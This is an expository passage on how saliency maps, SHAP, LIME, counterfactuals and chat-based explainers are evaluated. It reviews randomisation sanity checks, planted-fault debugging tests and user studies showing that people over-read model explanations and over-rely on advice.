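One reply is that the result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. The map for a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the map for a trained network should highlight it too. So similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model.

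They designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to a trained network, but highlighted both objects when applied to a random one. The method can therefore respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. This doesn't make it reliable for every use, because a 2020 experiment by Adebayo's group again found that it barely responded to changes in the upper layers of a large image classifier.

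Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make a more damaging objection, which is that random noise can pass. The checks often measure similarity with an index called SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If one map is random dots, the covariance averages zero and the factor is small. Since a low similarity counts as a pass, a program that ignored the model and drew random dots would do very well. This may partly explain the gradient's good results, because gradient maps of ReLU networks are notoriously noisy.

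Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same when layers of a model are randomised. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, randomising the layers above can't make the output depend on it. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When the researchers randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 kinds of object stayed noticeably correlated with the originals. An explanation that changed completely would have exaggerated how much the model had changed.

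Binder and colleagues also covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, reversing the ranking from the randomisation checks. The blurring test favours methods that suit the particular change it makes to the image, so it doesn't settle the ranking either. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Binder and colleagues warn against making randomisation checks a primary criterion for choosing or discarding methods.

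An explanation has failed in an important way if it stays the same while the model's outputs change a lot, but a change in the explanation may just be noise.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two ways to repair the check. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex an explanation becomes after full randomisation, which avoids comparing two maps with a biased index.

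Researchers still use this check regularly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the tests of fidelity. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to a weather-forecasting model and describes passing the check as necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity.

Recent results also show that the conclusion can depend on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method called SplitLRP and tests it by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. The new maps ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a correlation of about 1.00, but SSIM was only about 0.5. The correlation suggests that the method ignored the change, while the SSIM score could be read as a reasonable response to it. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict after full randomisation. Cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the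 map hardly changed, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

In tests on models of the Earth's weather, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the trained model's explanations with those of randomised copies. It also compares the randomised copies' explanations with one another, which provides a reference level. The trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other. An analyst can interpret this more easily than a similarity score alone, because it suggests that training contributed something to the explanation that the architecture and the input didn't.

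### Can explanations find a planted error?

Researchers can run a more realistic test by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using 15 attribution methods and a network that distinguished birds from dogs.

One deliberately introduced fault was a training set in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified scenes that contained no animal with 97% accuracy. The attribution methods highlighted the background, so in this case they agreed on something true.

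To test another fault, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared the heat map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned its correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the 15 methods, so none gave a clear sign of the error. An analyst therefore can't count each normal-looking heat map as a further reason to think the labels are right. The maps may still be faithful, because a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" may still be relying on the part of the image that shows the dog.

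In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the argument from agreement. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. Some networks were trained on images in which a hidden cue marked one of the answers. In the bone-age task, for example, every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other networks were trained on clean images and hardly used the tag.

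The researchers then gave images with the tag to both kinds of network and compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Two random images compared this way would score well below 0.1.

| Task | Does the network rely on the tag? | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
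| Bone age | no | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis | no | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breed | no | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag even for the dog-breed network that didn't rely on it. The gradient score was higher for that network than for the one that did. An analyst normally has only one model and would see four methods agree that the tag was important. But if each method flags the tag about equally often whether or not a network relies on it, even four flags together are not evidence that the network does.

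The maps may not have been completely wrong. The researchers counted a network as not relying on the tag if adding it rarely changed the prediction, so the tag could still have shifted the scores slightly. The tag is also a sharp, high-contrast shape, which these methods may tend to highlight whether or not the network relies on it.

The methods had the opposite problem with a third kind of cue, a blurred background, which they struggled to reveal even in networks that depended on it. Four heat maps with nothing suspicious in them are therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't depend on a hidden cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal cues nobody knew to look for.

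Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who didn't know about possible hidden cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the group using a method called TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2 out of 5. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the analyst has named, such as "hospital tag". Analysts can therefore use it to test a particular suspicion, whereas with a heat map they have to notice the problem themselves.

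### Testing the claim on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested which networks relied on the tag without using an explanation. They took untagged images that the network had not put in the class associated with the tag, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They classified the network as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and every class.

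An analyst can test a claim from an explanation in the same way. Suppose a network is equally likely to belong to either of these two groups. If adding the tag to one randomly chosen image switches the prediction, the probability that the network relies on the tag rises to at least $0.85/(0.85+0.10)=0.89$, slightly more than two independent flags gave in the earlier example. If adding the tag to a second random image also switches the prediction, the probability rises to at least 0.98.

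Repeated tests of this kind also come much closer to the independence that the argument from agreement requires. When the analyst draws images at random, one result doesn't influence the next. There are usually thousands of images to draw from, but far fewer explanation methods with unrelated errors.

These tests require the analyst to suspect the tag before adding it, and their results apply only to the kinds of image tested. A dishonest developer could build a model that recognises the altered images and behaves well on them, as in the attack on LIME and SHAP. Realistic changes make this harder, and comparing the model's decisions on unaltered cases avoids the problem.

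Agreement is useful for deciding what to test. It lowers the chance that a result came from a problem such as an unlucky sample or a bug in one program. This evidence is strongest when the methods differ in their baselines, altered inputs and kinds of output. XALIGN describes a case in which three attributions agreed but the rules did not. An analyst who had run only the attributions would have missed the conflict.

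When two methods give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example, a split result left the analyst at 0.43, close to the starting point. Methods that address different questions may both be right, even if their results seem to conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism inside a neural network. A third study found that each was partly correct, but that differences in their experiments prevented a direct comparison of their results. Lan and colleagues recommend running each method on random models as well as real ones, and changing the parts of the network that supposedly matter to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

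The bank's analyst can run a similar test for the refused applicant. If several explanations agree that the two missed payments lowered the applicant's score, which was 39, the analyst can write down a prediction that the score will rise when the number of missed payments is changed to zero, then run the model with that change. If the score stays at 39, the missed payments made no difference on their own for this applicant, even if several charts rank them first.

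## Why do people read more into explanations than they say?

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still leave an analyst with a false belief, because people tend to draw conclusions about things the explanation doesn't cover. They guess at missing details, assume that a few predictions are typical of the whole model, and link separate facts into one causal story. Faithfulness tests can't detect these mistakes because they compare the explanation with the model and don't measure what the reader concludes.

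### Filling in the gaps

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people guess at missing details in an online experiment with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used two models simple enough to read directly, a logistic regression and a decision tree, which predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). Because the researchers could check every explanation against the model, they could attribute any mistake to the reader.

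Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall;
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed;
- a counterfactual;
- the model itself, as an equation with its weights or as a tree diagram.

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and had to mark each statement as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For example, the decision surface showed whether raising a person's glucose to 135 would change the result. Participants could not tell from it whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features, because it showed nothing about the other five.

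| Explanation | Correct when the explanation contained the answer | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the three approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so for three of the explanations, people did worse than chance at noticing that the answer was missing.

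One reason may be that participants were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". It was the right answer to half the questions, but they chose it for less than a quarter. Some may also have relied on general knowledge. For example, "cannot infer" was the right answer for the statement that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would believe without seeing a chart.

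The researchers conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading. This holds if we compare the two charts with the counterfactual. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and people over-read it about as often as they did the charts, with no significant difference. The unanswerable statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been more tempting. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't protect people from over-reading it, because participants who did better on the answerable statements did no better on the unanswerable ones.

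Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 when the explanation contained the answer and 67 when it didn't, even though accuracy fell from 64% to below 30%. People who got answerable statements right were more confident than those who got them wrong, but on unanswerable statements, people who wrongly thought they knew the answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't know. The difference on unanswerable statements was significant only for feature importance and the model itself. An analyst therefore can't rely on feeling certain to tell whether a conclusion came from the explanation or was a guess.

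The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* suggest how the guesses arise. Xuan and colleagues asked nine people to extract facts from explanations of their credit model, including facts that the explanations didn't contain. The interviewees usually understood the information they were shown. When a fact was missing, they often assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. Some, for instance, judged a feature's importance from its what-if curve. That judgment can be badly wrong, because an applicant with an exactly average income can have a steep income curve and a SHAP score for income of about zero.

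The researchers call such explanations "leaky", meaning that they hide complicated details people need to interpret them correctly. The score of −8 for income in the first loan example is leaky because the chart leaves out the background cases.

### From a few predictions to the whole model

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term that Rozenblit and Keil introduced in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanism. People overestimated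 their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The illusion arises partly because people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. Someone who learns from an attribution chart that a model uses income, debt and credit history may easily feel they know how it combines them.

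In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested for the illusion with local SHAP explanations. They studied 40 people who worked with a moderator on a video call and 107 crowd workers who worked alone. Participants played private lenders reviewing a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. The spreadsheet showed each request's risk of default, which a random forest of 100 decision trees had predicted from seven features. A cell was red if its value had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it, and hovering over the cell showed its SHAP score. Participants could also load more requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

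They explored for up to ten minutes and then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked. Next, they took an eight-question test of simulatability, in which they predicted the model's output for six applicants and twice picked the riskiest or safest of three. Finally, they saw how many questions they had got right. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features.

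| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings between exploring the scores and seeing their results. They had reason to, since the moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

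The moderated participants became less sure as soon as they had to write down their account. The crowd workers hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think that writing an explanation exposes gaps in people's understanding only if they make an effort, and the crowd workers spent less than four minutes exploring the scores, while the moderated group spent almost ten. This is plausible, but the groups differed in other ways too, since the researchers recruited one through a university and the other online.

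The study shows that a high self-rating after reading explanations is weak evidence of understanding. It doesn't show that SHAP caused most of the overconfidence, because the crowd workers already rated themselves 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and everyone who took the test had seen SHAP scores. Part of the final drop in ratings may also be an ordinary reaction to a poor mark. Researchers still collect self-ratings of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that text written by a language model alongside explanation charts raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that easy access to answers from AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding.

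Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. They scanned columns for patterns of colour, looked for outliers and compared pairs of applicants. They also copied an applicant into the simulator and changed one value at a time, which is a good way to learn what the model does. They had more trouble deciding how far to generalise. One participant concluded that credit history alone determined the prediction, then loaded more requests and found an exception.

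Others remembered what they had seen in the form of small stories, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another feature that mattered, such as gender. Some assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction. When the number of dependants didn't follow that pattern, they called the model illogical. All six realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much.

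### Explaining a fault away

Professionals make similar mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predicted income from 1994 US census data. Five used SHAP on a boosted-tree model. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read it directly. Both tools ranked the features overall, plotted single features and explained individual predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the task.

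| Problem | Form it took | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps in the data | The researchers set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | They asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | The data recorded education twice | 3 of 11 |
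| Arbitrary bands | Working hours came in bands such as 30–60 a week | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | They asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, yet on average they earned it for only about 2.5 of the six problems. Nearly everyone noticed the outdated data, which was raised in the question. The other four faults in the data were harder to see, and participants caught them 11 times out of a possible 44. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

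The false ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. The charts were faithful to the model, which had learned to associate being 38 with a high income. One participant wasn't sure why the spike was there but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another, who gave the highest possible confidence ratings, ran a separate statistical test and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test and SHAP both relied on the altered ages, so their agreement could not reveal the fault.

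Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not measurably less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready to deploy than not.

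Many participants supported their ratings with stories. One who had seen scrambled charts wrote that "the charts in combination help you infer reasonable things about the model", and explained why a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income. That story was plausible for American incomes in 1994, so the participant could believe it even though the charts were wrong about the model.

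Few participants knew what the numbers on the charts meant. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in explanations of individual predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. Experience may help, but the study found only a correlation and didn't test whether training would have the same effect.

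Neither part of the study included a group without explanation tools. The data scientists might have missed as many problems by looking at the data alone, so the results don't show that the tools made them worse at finding problems.

### From the model to the world

Readers may also take a counterfactual as guidance about real-world causes. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom on how to increase his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment.

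People who saw counterfactuals were more willing than the other groups to recommend acting on the study's nine factors, which included expensive haircuts and an office plant. But their belief that the factors predict salary was not significantly stronger than that of the group that saw only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary more than their beliefs about what correlates with one. With about 30 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in beliefs about prediction. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations weakened the counterfactuals' effect.

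Tešić and Hahn invented the counterfactuals without using a real model, so their experiment tested how people respond to the wording. The danger of reading too much into an explanation also depends on what the model is for. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, an applicant who changes the right input can change the decision. But a model that predicts salaries doesn't affect what Tom's employer pays him.

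### Two true explanations and a false rule

We can learn little from these experiments about people who combine different explanation methods. In the disease-risk study, Xuan and colleagues attached each explanation to a different disease and patient so that participants couldn't carry information from one to the next. The lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues combined many explanations, but all came from SHAP. The data scientists came closer because they looked at several kinds of chart, but each used only one tool. In the *Explanation Navigator* interviews, people could get extra explanations through a dashboard and a chatbot, but these didn't reliably correct misreadings they had already formed.

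The claim that comparing methods creates new false beliefs is therefore an inference, not an experimental result. We expect this because one method's output can seem to supply exactly what another leaves out. A small loan model shows how this could happen. The model uses only income and missed payments, and the bank approves scores of 50 or more.

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
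| Income of £45,000 or more | 60 | 58 |
| Income below £45,000 | 56 | 30 |

The bank refuses only people who have both a low income and missed payments. One such applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments and scores 30. The analyst runs SHAP with a successful applicant as the background case, who earns £50,000, has no missed payments and scores 60. If we change income first, the score falls by 4 points, and the missed payments take off another 26. If we change missed payments first, the score falls by 2, and income takes off another 28. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −16 for income and −14 for missed payments.

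The analyst also runs a counterfactual method, which finds that the bank would have approved this applicant with an income of £45,000. That is correct too, because the score would have been 58. The analyst then reasons as follows:

1. Income lowered this applicant's score more than missed payments did. (True, compared with the chosen background case.)
2. With an income of £45,000, this applicant would have got the loan. (True.)
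3. The bank therefore refuses people who earn less than £45,000. (False: the inference fails here.)

The counterfactual shows that an income of £45,000 is enough for someone with two missed payments. The analyst has read this as a minimum income for everyone, but a person on £30,000 with no missed payments scores 56 and gets the loan. The refused applicant would also have got the loan with a clean payment record instead of a higher income.

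The SHAP chart makes the false rule more convincing because it ranks income first. But a low income on its own takes off only 4 points. The other 12 points in income's SHAP value of −16 are half of a 24-point penalty that applies only when someone has both a low income and missed payments. Neither the chart nor the counterfactual shows that this penalty exists.

The mistake would matter to someone checking whether the bank excludes people on low incomes, and to a low earner with a clean record who heard about the rule and decided not to apply.

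Pairing explanations can also prevent mistakes. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each covers what people tend to misread in the other. In their example, an attribution ranks cholesterol as the largest contributor to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack, so the person may think lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual suggests lower blood pressure and more exercise, so they might think those two features matter most. A person who sees both explanations can avoid both errors.

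The proposal is reasonable, but the researchers left user testing to future work. Pairing two explanations also can't fill a gap they share. The researchers note that attributions leave out information about interactions between features and about the model as a whole, while counterfactuals leave out how the same change would affect other predictions. The false loan rule falls into this shared gap, because neither explanation covers low earners with clean payment records.

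The analyst could disprove the rule by running the model once on such a person, but would first have to notice that the rule covers people neither explanation described.

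## Do several explanations help people understand a model better than one?

In the most direct test of this question, students who read four kinds of explanation together did not become measurably better at predicting a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 answers about two neural networks from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

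One network sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The other predicted income from the 1994 census records described earlier. The researchers gave each student one kind of data and one kind of explanation:

- a LIME list of up to five weighted features;
- an Anchors rule;
- a prototype, meaning a similar past case, with the features that made it similar;
- a series of small edits that changes the model's prediction, which is a type of counterfactual;
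- a composite of all four.

About half the answers came from a forward test. The students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. After that they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again.

The other answers came from a counterfactual test. The students saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and had to work out what the model would predict for the altered version. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original case.

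Before seeing explanations, the students were correct about 63% of the time on text and 71% on census records. The table shows the change in their accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points with a 95% margin of error, and their ratings of how well the explanations showed the model's reasons.

| Explanation | Change on text | Change on census records | Rating on text (1–7) | Rating on census records (1–7) |
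|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

LIME on census records is the only clear improvement in the table. The composite included LIME, but students who saw the composite hardly improved on the same records. They still gave the composite the second-highest rating for both kinds of data.

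### What the controls and the wide margins mean

In earlier simulation tests, people could do well without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal used four controls to prevent this:

- Students never had to predict a case whose own explanation they had seen. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, which gives the answer away.
- The first round measured how much students could learn from the examples alone.
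- The cases included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so a student could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model would agree.
- Students had to answer every question. Otherwise, a rule that covers very few cases could look excellent because people would answer only when it applied.

No control group studied the examples twice without explanations, so part of any gain may come from a second look at the same material rather than from the explanations.

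The margins are wide because each combination of data and explanation had few students, in some cases only three. Everyone working with the same kind of data also answered questions about the same cases, which made the groups easier to compare, but each extra student added less information than one who answered new questions would have.

The composite's result on text is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. If the true effect is about 4 points, the researchers would need more than eight times as much data to distinguish it from zero. Even the 11-point gap between LIME and the composite on census records is uncertain. Combining the two margins gives roughly ±14, so the experiment doesn't show that adding three explanations to LIME made people perform worse.

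LIME's gain also warrants some caution. The researchers analysed the answers once by kind of data and once by kind of test, which gave 20 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one result below the usual 5% threshold. They found two: LIME's gain and a gain of 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test.

One film review shows how four explanations can all omit what a reader needs to predict a model's rating. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It rated the review negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The Anchors rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave every listed word a tiny weight. The series of edits led to a different negative sentence, and the prototype was a review of another film, with no important words marked. After reading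 explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted that the rating would change.

Students' ratings did not reliably predict whether an explanation had helped. In the counterfactual test on text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for census records was almost the same. These ranges don't rule out a modest link, but a developer who asked the students which explanations to use would have chosen the composite over the Anchors rule without any evidence that the composite taught them more.

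### Five methods in a dashboard or a chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested several explanations as part of a decision. In it, 306 people judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They first answered on their own, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right for seven of the ten applicants.

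One group saw only the advice. Four other groups could also consult five explanations: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, the path through a decision tree, a curve of how one feature affects predictions in general, and a tool for changing the application and rerunning the model. They reached these explanations in different ways:

- a dashboard with one tab per method;
- a scripted chat, in which people chose questions from buttons and menus;
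- a guided chat, which also brought up the three features each person had named as reasons for their first decision;
- a chat run by the language model GPT-4, in which people could type any question.

The main danger in such a task is over-reliance, or following wrong advice from a model. The fourth column of the table shows how well people avoided over-reliance.

| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | Trust that the system was understandable and predictable | Match with SHAP's top features |
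|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | lowest | not compared |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | higher than advice only | higher than GPT-4 chat |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | higher than advice only | higher than GPT-4 chat |
| Guided chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | higher than advice only | higher than GPT-4 chat |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | no clear difference from the others | lowest |

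People given explanations followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, and no group matched the 70% that a person would get by always following the advice. The groups with explanations also spent longer on the study, averaging 34 minutes with the dashboard, 52 with the scripted chat, 45 with the guided chat and 62 with GPT-4, compared with 22 with advice only.

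Adding a language model made over-reliance worse. When the advice was wrong, people using the GPT-4 chat kept a correct answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people using the dashboard. Some asked the assistant for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. However, the researchers recruited the chat group after the others, so differences between the people may have contributed. The percentages are also imprecise because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations.

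He and colleagues found no significant differences between the dashboard, scripted chat and guided chat groups in how well participants thought they understood the system, or in any measure of trust. These results give little support to the statement in their abstract that a chat assistant can improve understanding and trust compared with a dashboard.

The test of understanding also doesn't separate understanding the model from agreeing with it. After each decision, participants named the three features that had influenced them most, and the researchers compared these with SHAP's ranking for the model. Someone who knew exactly what the model relied on but rejected a bad recommendation might therefore score badly. People who scored well made more accurate decisions, but they also agreed with the model more and were less likely to resist wrong advice.

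The GPT-4 group's low score is still worrying because its members consulted SHAP more often than people using the two scripted assistants. They apparently saw SHAP's ranking and gave different reasons anyway. The score can't show whether they misunderstood the model or had their own criteria.

The researchers suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the influential features were more likely to follow wrong advice. This is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it, since trusting people may both rate their understanding highly and follow advice.

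The experiment compared having five explanation methods available with having none. Nobody had just one, so we can't tell whether one well-chosen method would have done better or worse than five.

### Newer tests of chat assistants

An experiment from May 2026 used better measures of understanding. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a generalised additive model, whose curves people can read directly. The researchers trained the model on too little data, which gave it some visible faults, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

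Both groups saw the same dashboard of curves. One group could also ask a language-model assistant about them, while the other had fixed written questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then took the tests without either kind of help. They had to predict rentals, answer questions about the model's curves and identify where the model made large errors.

| Test | Chat assistant | Written questions and answers | Comparison |
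|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they would not expect a much larger sample to change this substantially, but their sample of 42 people is too small to confirm that. On questions about the model's behaviour, the result is compatible with the chat group scoring anywhere from roughly 9 points lower to 15 points higher.

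Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but they identified only about a third of its weak spots. They may have used common sense about cycling or the feedback to correct the model's predictions, without learning much about its decision logic. People's decisions can therefore improve without their understanding of the model improving as much.

In October 2026, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla compared a chat assistant with a dashboard more directly in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. Both tools gave access to the same heart-disease model and to SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if changes. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five, partly because their answers showed signs of AI assistance. The remaining five used both tools.

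The most useful result comes from asking which feature contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the chat assistant, four of the five people gave the top feature from that patient's SHAP scores. With the dashboard, all five gave the top feature for the model overall, and two of them said they weren't sure which ranking the question meant. The dashboard showed local and global charts side by side, and having both made it easier to pick the wrong one. However, the question was about a different patient with each tool, and five people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is.

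The chat assistant also caused confusion. One participant, asked to describe the model that made the predictions, said it was Gemini, the language model running the chat. Someone who makes this mistake can't sensibly judge whether the heart-disease model is reliable.

Participants typically rated the chat two points out of five higher than the other tool for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but trusted both equally. All three interviewees wanted a single tool that combined the two. That preference is useful for designers, but it doesn't show that a combined tool would prevent either mistake.

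Barbu and colleagues also kept the language model from handling the results. It chose which explanation to run, and ordinary software displayed the output in a fixed format. By contrast, the GPT-4 assistant in the loan experiment described the explanations in its own words. A fixed display prevents the language model from misreporting a SHAP score, although the reader can still misinterpret the score.

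### Feeling more certain about the same chart

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) isolates the effect of well-written text on people's confidence. In the experiment, 128 people looked at seven explanation charts on subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and defective circuit boards. They saw each chart once alone and once with an accompanying text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5. Agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35. Agreement that they trusted its prediction rose by 0.26 on average. The gains were similar for local and global explanations. An earlier run, with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, gave similar gains of 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

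The study did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly, and each scenario contained only one chart. It therefore measured how well participants thought they understood a single explanation with added text, rather than how well they actually understood several explanations.

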